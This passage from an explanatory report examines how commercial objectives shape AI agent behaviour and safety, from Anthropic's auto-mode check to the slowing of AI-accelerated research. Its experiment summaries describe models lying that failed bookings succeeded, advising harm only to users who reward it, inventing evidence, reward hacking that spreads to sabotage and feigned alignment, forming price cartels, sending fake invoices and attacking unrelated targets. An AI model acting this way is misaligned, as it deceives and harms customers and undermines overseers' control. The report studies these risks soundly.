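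The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they were easier to recognise than many real ones. In the March tests, the check caught only 83 per cent of the actions Claude had really attempted.

### Evidence from real use and outside testers

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged these for review, and the users had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent.

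Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but users had chosen which mode to work in. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who turned it on may have been more skilled or working on safer tasks. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rate for each mode. With hypothetical rates of 1 per cent for manual sessions and 3 per cent for auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common overall in auto mode, at 0.072 per cent of all sessions compared with 0.063 per cent in manual mode.

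Two outside companies tested the check at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. It also improved on attacks that Apollo hadn't shared with Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't simply trained it to recognise particular examples.

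In Trajectory Labs' tests of planted instructions, none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding agent Codex, which had its own automated reviewer. This is stronger evidence that Anthropic's models resist such attacks than that its check stops them, because only 0.09 per cent succeeded against recent Claude models with no check at all. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

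All of this evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned, and it mostly compares auto mode with a user who isn't paying attention. That comparison is fair for many customers, but Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. The August comparison also left out sandboxing, which isolates the agent so that its mistakes can do little damage. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but inconvenient, because users have to set up each new connection to the outside.

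### Do commerce and safety agree here?

Anthropic has a clear commercial reason for the change, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more paid work in a day. Claude Code's users already spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to another Anthropic report. The August announcement promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours on large tasks.

Anthropic also says that users of auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase, because the people who adopted it may have been the keenest users, who would have submitted more anyway. The number of pull requests is also only a proxy for useful work, since an agent can raise it by splitting one useful change into three. Anthropic gives no figures on how many of the extra changes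 worked or how long colleagues spent reviewing them.

For people who had switched off their approval prompts, commercial and safety interests align. Auto mode's automated check is much safer than no check, and it barely slows them down. Anthropic also stopped charging users on individual and Team plans for the computing the check uses, which removed a reason to avoid it. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report, Claude Code's creator said that the team itself had long used only auto mode.

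But a new default mostly affects people who haven't changed their settings. Users who had already chosen to work without prompts by default kept that setting, though Claude Code might show them a one-time offer to switch. Those who still received prompts were switched to auto mode automatically. About half of command-line users had rules approving some commands in advance, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so some of the people switched gained a check on commands that had previously run without one. Others had been reading every prompt, and the change may have made Claude Code less safe for them unless they noticed it and switched back.

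Anthropic could have helped the first group without moving the second, for example by offering auto mode only to people who had turned their prompts off or written very broad rules. That would have left the inattentive majority clicking "approve", which the experiment suggests is worse. Nobody has published an estimate of how many careful reviewers there were, so it's hard to say how much safety was lost by moving them too. The new default probably made most users safer and a minority somewhat less safe, while also making Anthropic money.

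### What people lose when they stop reviewing steps

Approving individual steps gives people a chance to learn what their software does. Someone who watches Claude change a payment system will probably understand it better than someone who sees only the finished program. Gwern expects people who hand over decisions to lose the skill needed to check them, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions. If that happens to programmers, they will also become worse at reviewing finished work, which several of Anthropic's customers now rely on. At Adobe, for example, engineers receive completed changes to web pages for review.

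Reviewing the end result can catch a badly written program, which the automated check doesn't try to do, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent to a customer. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8 per cent of actions on its public API appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would take about four irreversible ones, and one of those could matter more than all the day's other actions.

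Human review is also independent of the company that built the agent. Claude and the model that checks it both come from Anthropic, so they may share blind spots. A person reading the steps might notice an agent cheating on its tests or showing other misalignment. Models in some experiments have learned such behavior from coding tasks. Anthropic wrote in March that it didn't currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. That makes losing human review less serious for now, but it also leaves the company with few real cases on which to test the checking model.

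Users can keep some of this oversight without approving every command. They rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so asking them about the purpose of a task seems to hold their attention better than asking about each step. Reviewing a plan won't catch an agent that later exceeds it, and an automated check is more useful for that than a tired person.

The extension to other Claude apps is harder to judge because Anthropic's published data cover only Claude Code. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work and have colleagues who review it before release. Someone who asks Claude to sort out a shared folder or reply to a landlord may have neither. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

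## Experiments that give language models commercial objectives

Company histories can't show how much of a system's behaviour came from its commercial objective, because other things changed at the same time. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, and Claude Code's users chose whether to try auto mode. In an experiment, researchers can keep the model and the task the same and change only the objective. But they usually have to simulate the customers, and real customers might react differently.

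Researchers can give a language model an objective by training it, for example by rewarding replies that sell more. The resulting habits can remain even when nobody mentions the objective. Researchers can also state a goal in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. These experiments measure how a finished model weighs the new goal against the conduct its developers taught it. A business can remove a stated goal itself by deleting it from the system prompt, but removing a learned habit usually takes more training.

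### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who chose between two versions of each text, and training made the models more likely to write the version the majority preferred. One of the two training methods, text feedback, also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

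The table shows the results for models trained with text feedback, which won slightly more contests on average. It compares each trained model with its original on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content.

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the original | Harmful messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
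| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

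The paper's abstract gives relative changes, which sound more dramatic than the absolute numbers. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract also combines gains and harms from different training runs, for example by listing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism in its election figures.

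Qwen's social media posts are the clearest evidence that a model can become more popular and less truthful at the same time. After training, one post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, when the article said at least 78. The evidence from sales pitches is much weaker. Over three checks, GPT-4o found misrepresentation in an average of about 23 of Llama's pitches before training and 27 after, but two of the checks found no difference. Qwen's pitches became slightly more deceptive but hardly more successful. Llama's social media posts won more readers while containing less disinformation.

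El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, income and education. The trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation rose by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. But election disinformation was unchanged on average and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 per cent, so part of the original result did not replicate. Counting populism as misalignment is also debatable, since many human candidates use it honestly to win votes.

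Models trained on the versions of their writing that an audience prefers might become less careful than untrained models because of the further training on their own writing, regardless of which versions the audience prefers. A control model trained on randomly chosen versions would separate the two effects. The Oxford researchers who trained chatbots to be warm used a similar control by training some to be cold.

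El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, whose safeguards rejected the election material. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the kind of thumbs-up signal that OpenAI later added to ChatGPT's training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on ratings from simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model. In each round, they collected new ratings of the latest model's replies.

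In one setting, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot admitted it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to do so, although its initial safety training had made it discourage such behaviour.

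Most real users would probably dislike being encouraged to harm themselves, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them.

A hypothetical example shows why training can find such a small group. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve of careful advice 90 per cent of the time and harmful advice 10 per cent of the time, and the other 20 do the reverse. Giving everyone careful advice earns 884 thumbs-up. Giving everyone harmful advice earns 116, but giving harmful advice to the 20 and careful advice to the rest earns 900. A product manager would see approval rise from 88.4 to 90 per cent, which looks like a modest improvement.

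Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, and neither worked reliably. Adding standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice. It improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had mostly failed to detect the problem even before the examples were added. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. However, the booking chatbot stopped lying only to learn to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

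Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Partly for ethical reasons, they used simulated users instead of real ones, and they designed the simulated users to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward harm, but not how many ChatGPT users rate replies this way.

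### Persuading a sceptical listener

Later studies have found deception with other objectives. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception in bargaining agents tested and fine-tuned in simulation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to persuade, using records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each trained model acted as the prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. A larger Qwen model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three messages. The reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

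The smaller model at first raised a sceptical juror's probability from 10 per cent to 59 per cent on average. After 100 training steps, the figure was 96 per cent, and the model's invented claims had increased from about one per trial to more than six. It also invented more claims when the researchers had it sell houses or give nutrition advice, neither of which was part of its training.

Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so honest methods could earn reward too. But the model could earn the same reward with an invented witness as with a sound argument. It used false information in 73 per cent of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training with a sceptical one. Scepticism makes a customer harder to persuade, but it may not keep a seller honest unless the customer can also detect false claims.

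Some of the invented claims were mistakes rather than lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial. Teaching a model to detect invented claims did not reliably make it more honest. The best remedy Wei and colleagues tried combined guidance on acceptable methods, some honest examples to imitate, and a reward penalty for misleading output.

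### How cheating on coding tasks spreads

Rewarding a coding model when its program passes its tests is an inexpensive way to improve a skill that customers pay for, though it isn't a commercial objective in itself. But the model can also earn the reward by cheating, for example by making the program stop early and report that every test succeeded.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about possible cheats, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code for safety research. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when narrow training leads to wider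 misbehaviour like this.

Stopping the cheating prevented the problem. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. The most surprising fix was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable for this task. The model still learns to cheat, but it is following instructions when it does so, and the habit doesn't spread in the same way.

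*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) later found the same pattern. Misalignment rose clearly in training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it didn't. Models that cheated under inoculation prompts scored about as well as models that had never cheated. The researchers also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but learning to cheat still made it misaligned. Permission to cheat seems to prevent misalignment when it is in the training prompt, but not when the model holds it only as a general belief.

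Anthropic's experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to this, because the researchers had told the model about the cheats. The fixes may also be less effective than they look, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until a cue in the context triggers it. The chatbot that misled only gullible users is a similar case, because a test without such users would have missed the problem.

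### Telling a model to make money

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the company Andon Labs, gives a model a commercial goal through its prompt, without changing the model itself. The prompt includes the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". The agent gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating by email and handling customer complaints. In the arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

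Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that average balances in games without competitors vary widely between models.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
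| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one example, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

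All these models had the same goal, so the goal alone can't explain why some lied and others didn't. How their developers trained them must account for much of the difference. The model that earned the most never lied, so lying wasn't necessary to succeed.

Among Claude models, however, those that behaved better have sometimes earned less. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and made about $1,900 less than Opus 5. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had reported that Opus 4.8 also colluded less than earlier versions and performed worse. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that honesty reduced their earnings. The improvement didn't last in the next model, Claude Fable 5, which formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

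The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how one such cartel collapsed in July. The agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

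Management never intervened in these games and answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar schemes. The model broke 11 truces and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games.

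The results show what these models may do when they have one goal and nobody enforces rules. A real company would usually add its own rules, and could face a lawsuit for fixing prices. A model might also treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed, especially as the prompt says that only the balance counts.

### Changing only the instruction

Every agent in Vending-Bench has the profit goal, so the results can't separate the effect of the instruction from a model's usual behaviour. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models from different companies with and without a profit instruction. Each model worked as an assistant at a fictional manufacturer and read a document about a possible safety problem. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that they were still below the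 legal reporting threshold.

Some prompts said nothing about the assistant's objective. Others said that its main objective was to maximise profitability, while also warning it not to miss serious risks. Over 3,600 trials, the profit goal changed the models' advice:

- They recommended telling the board in 60.5 per cent of cases, down from 74.4 per cent.
- Judgments that dismissed the risk became 6.8 percentage points more common.
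- Their written reasoning used profit to justify dismissing the risk in 36.1 per cent of cases, up from 24.2 per cent.

The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99 per cent of cases, with or without the profit goal. Even without the goal, they often argued that an investigation would cost less than an accident, and they made that argument less often when given the goal.

Three of the eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed their judgments of the risk, while OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini dismissed it over 15 percentage points more often. This again suggests developers can train models to resist a commercial instruction. However, the study tested older or smaller models, so it can't show how the best models of late 2026 would respond.

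Because So chose documents that a competent reviewer could reasonably decide either way, some of the additional dismissals may have been correct. The experiment measured a shift in judgment rather than an increase in mistakes. Every model reported obvious dangers, regardless of its objective.

In four models, So also tested other wordings. Goals of efficiency and growth each raised dismissals by 9.7 points, slightly more than profit alone at 8.3, while a goal of safety had almost no effect. From this, So concludes that the direction of the objective matters. But a request for "sound business judgment" raised dismissals by 7.2 points without mentioning profit, so a model may become less cautious simply because it is asked to think like a manager. When the goal combined profit with safety, dismissals still rose by 6.4 points, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

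### Simulated buyers and real ones

El and Zou checked one of their results with people. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its 55.9 per cent success rate with customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The simulation was therefore a good substitute for people's first impressions of an advertisement.

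The participants were a poorer substitute for customers who had bought the product, because they only read the text. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the original description didn't mention. A real buyer who found that this was false could return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims and so reduce the misalignment. Such penalties work best for claims that customers can check. Someone who reads that a bombing killed 80 people, when it killed 78, has no product to return and will probably never learn of the error.

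Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which the startup gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so much spam that one person complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many messages that email providers blocked it, so it switched to sending strangers invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices, which came to $12,431. The seven agents earned nothing in 72 hours.

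Nobody paid in response to this behaviour, but the agents' training was already complete, so failing to earn money did not train them to behave better. When email providers blocked Qwen, its behaviour got worse. If a company used real earnings as a reward signal, the same failures would discourage spam and fake invoices, although the training could still favour deception that customers didn't notice.

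Andon Labs ran a more restrained test at the end of November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 12 sales across all the businesses, every one of which lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, without selling anything. Three days is too short for a bad reputation to affect sales, and the rules removed some of the easiest ways to cheat. The test still shows that a high balance in a simulation is weak evidence that an agent can attract real customers.

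El and Zou argue that simulated buyers will become more realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping, because real customers will then be language models too. Such an assistant could protect its user by comparing a seller's claims with the manufacturer's specifications in seconds. In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini played the customer and chose between pitches by reading them, without checking the claims against specifications.

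## Anthropic, AI that speeds up AI research, and the delay of November 2026

Anthropic sells Claude Code to other companies' programmers, and its own engineers use it to build the next Claude. A better coding agent therefore brings in revenue and speeds up Anthropic's own research. By the autumn of 2026 the effect on research was large enough for an outside organisation to estimate. In November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was slowing part of its work.

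### Why a developer automates its own research

A frontier developer's own engineers are convenient first customers for a coding agent. They can try an unfinished model without a contract, and the agent saves the company some very expensive labour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code, but now wrote most of the code at the biggest AI companies.

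Sales of coding agents also pay for more research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, before it slowed in the third quarter of 2026. More revenue buys more computing power, which helps make the next model better.

Faster research also protects a lead. Suppose two companies are three months apart. If AI doubles the leader's pace for a year and the rival's pace doesn't change, the leader ends the year 15 months ahead, measured at the old pace. If AI doubles only the rival's pace, the rival catches up in three months. Each company therefore has a reason to automate its research, whether or not the other does.

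In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, and said that it might fail. It's hard to judge whether OpenAI met the first goal because there is no agreed test for an "intern". The second deadline is more than a year away.

OpenAI has meanwhile held back some of its training in response to an incident in which a swarm of its agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance, a form of reward hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller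 runs.

### How the feedback loop works

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the loop in which a better model can do more research, which adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces a better model. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

AI that speeds up AI research accelerates progress only if it adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months to develop, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If each model takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third about 7.7. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, the second takes 14.4 months and the third about 17.3.

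Computing power may also be a limit, since a researcher who thinks twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. In an earlier version of the post, Davidson argued that research had already roughly doubled in speed without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest form of the objection. He still thought a shortage of computing power could slow the loop later.

The main danger is that people have less time to examine each model before it helps to build the next one. A flaw that testers miss could then affect later models. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's guess, though he had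 a commercial reason not to make it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests frontier AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

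METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
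| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure. And a model can improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier work.

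METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling on a multiplicative scale, AI multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and other factors multiply it by about 1.15. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

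The result surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress professionally for the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they write that one of them had previously given a 50 per cent chance that, before 2029, a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. After METR's report, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

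Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

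That reason is plausible on safety grounds, since publishing a faster training method would speed up the whole race. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

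Halfway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The redactions may have kept useful methods from competitors, but a figure for the share of computing power that goes to safety would have helped them much less.

METR isn't completely free of commercial influence either. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

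### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards on models with dangerous capabilities. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed the change to competition, telling the magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if others pressed ahead.

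Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which METR has reviewed. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

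A later version of the policy, effective from July, covers that possibility. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

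Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

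The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. But the public version made the company sound safely below a threshold that it privately thought it might have crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

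Anthropic changed its position within days, in documents for investors. In the first week of November, it said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, interpreted it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models.

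The order of events doesn't prove that METR's report caused the change. A company's lawyers also have a strong reason to disclose a risk, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a share filing. The disclosure could help sell shares too, because an investor may read "our AI is dramatically accelerating our research" as good news.

### What Anthropic slowed down

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to steal it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it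 if necessary.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety work. Customers can still use the existing Claude models, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continue. But according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company has paused broad releases of new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse weren't good enough for stronger systems.

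The last measure applies directly to the feedback loop. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he suggests. Caution about an untried rule may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that a company will do much less alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

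Amodei rejects a complete halt. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He also thinks a careful company can lead others to improve, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

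Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the field, and that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully. His argument for staying in front therefore depends on how much influence the extra lead gives, which he does not measure.

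### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

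| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

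The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic continues its other research. The waiting periods also have a limited effect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A wait matters more if a company repeats it for every model, since each generation then arrives and starts contributing later. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they are not independent, and Lifland describes his estimates as highly uncertain.

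Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may erase a large part of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI. That makes the delay a poor choice for anyone who mainly wants to gain time. But Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before a particular training run. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the model, six weeks of security work could be far more valuable than the estimate of time gained implies.

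But the measures fall well short of Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait for every developer would provide about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

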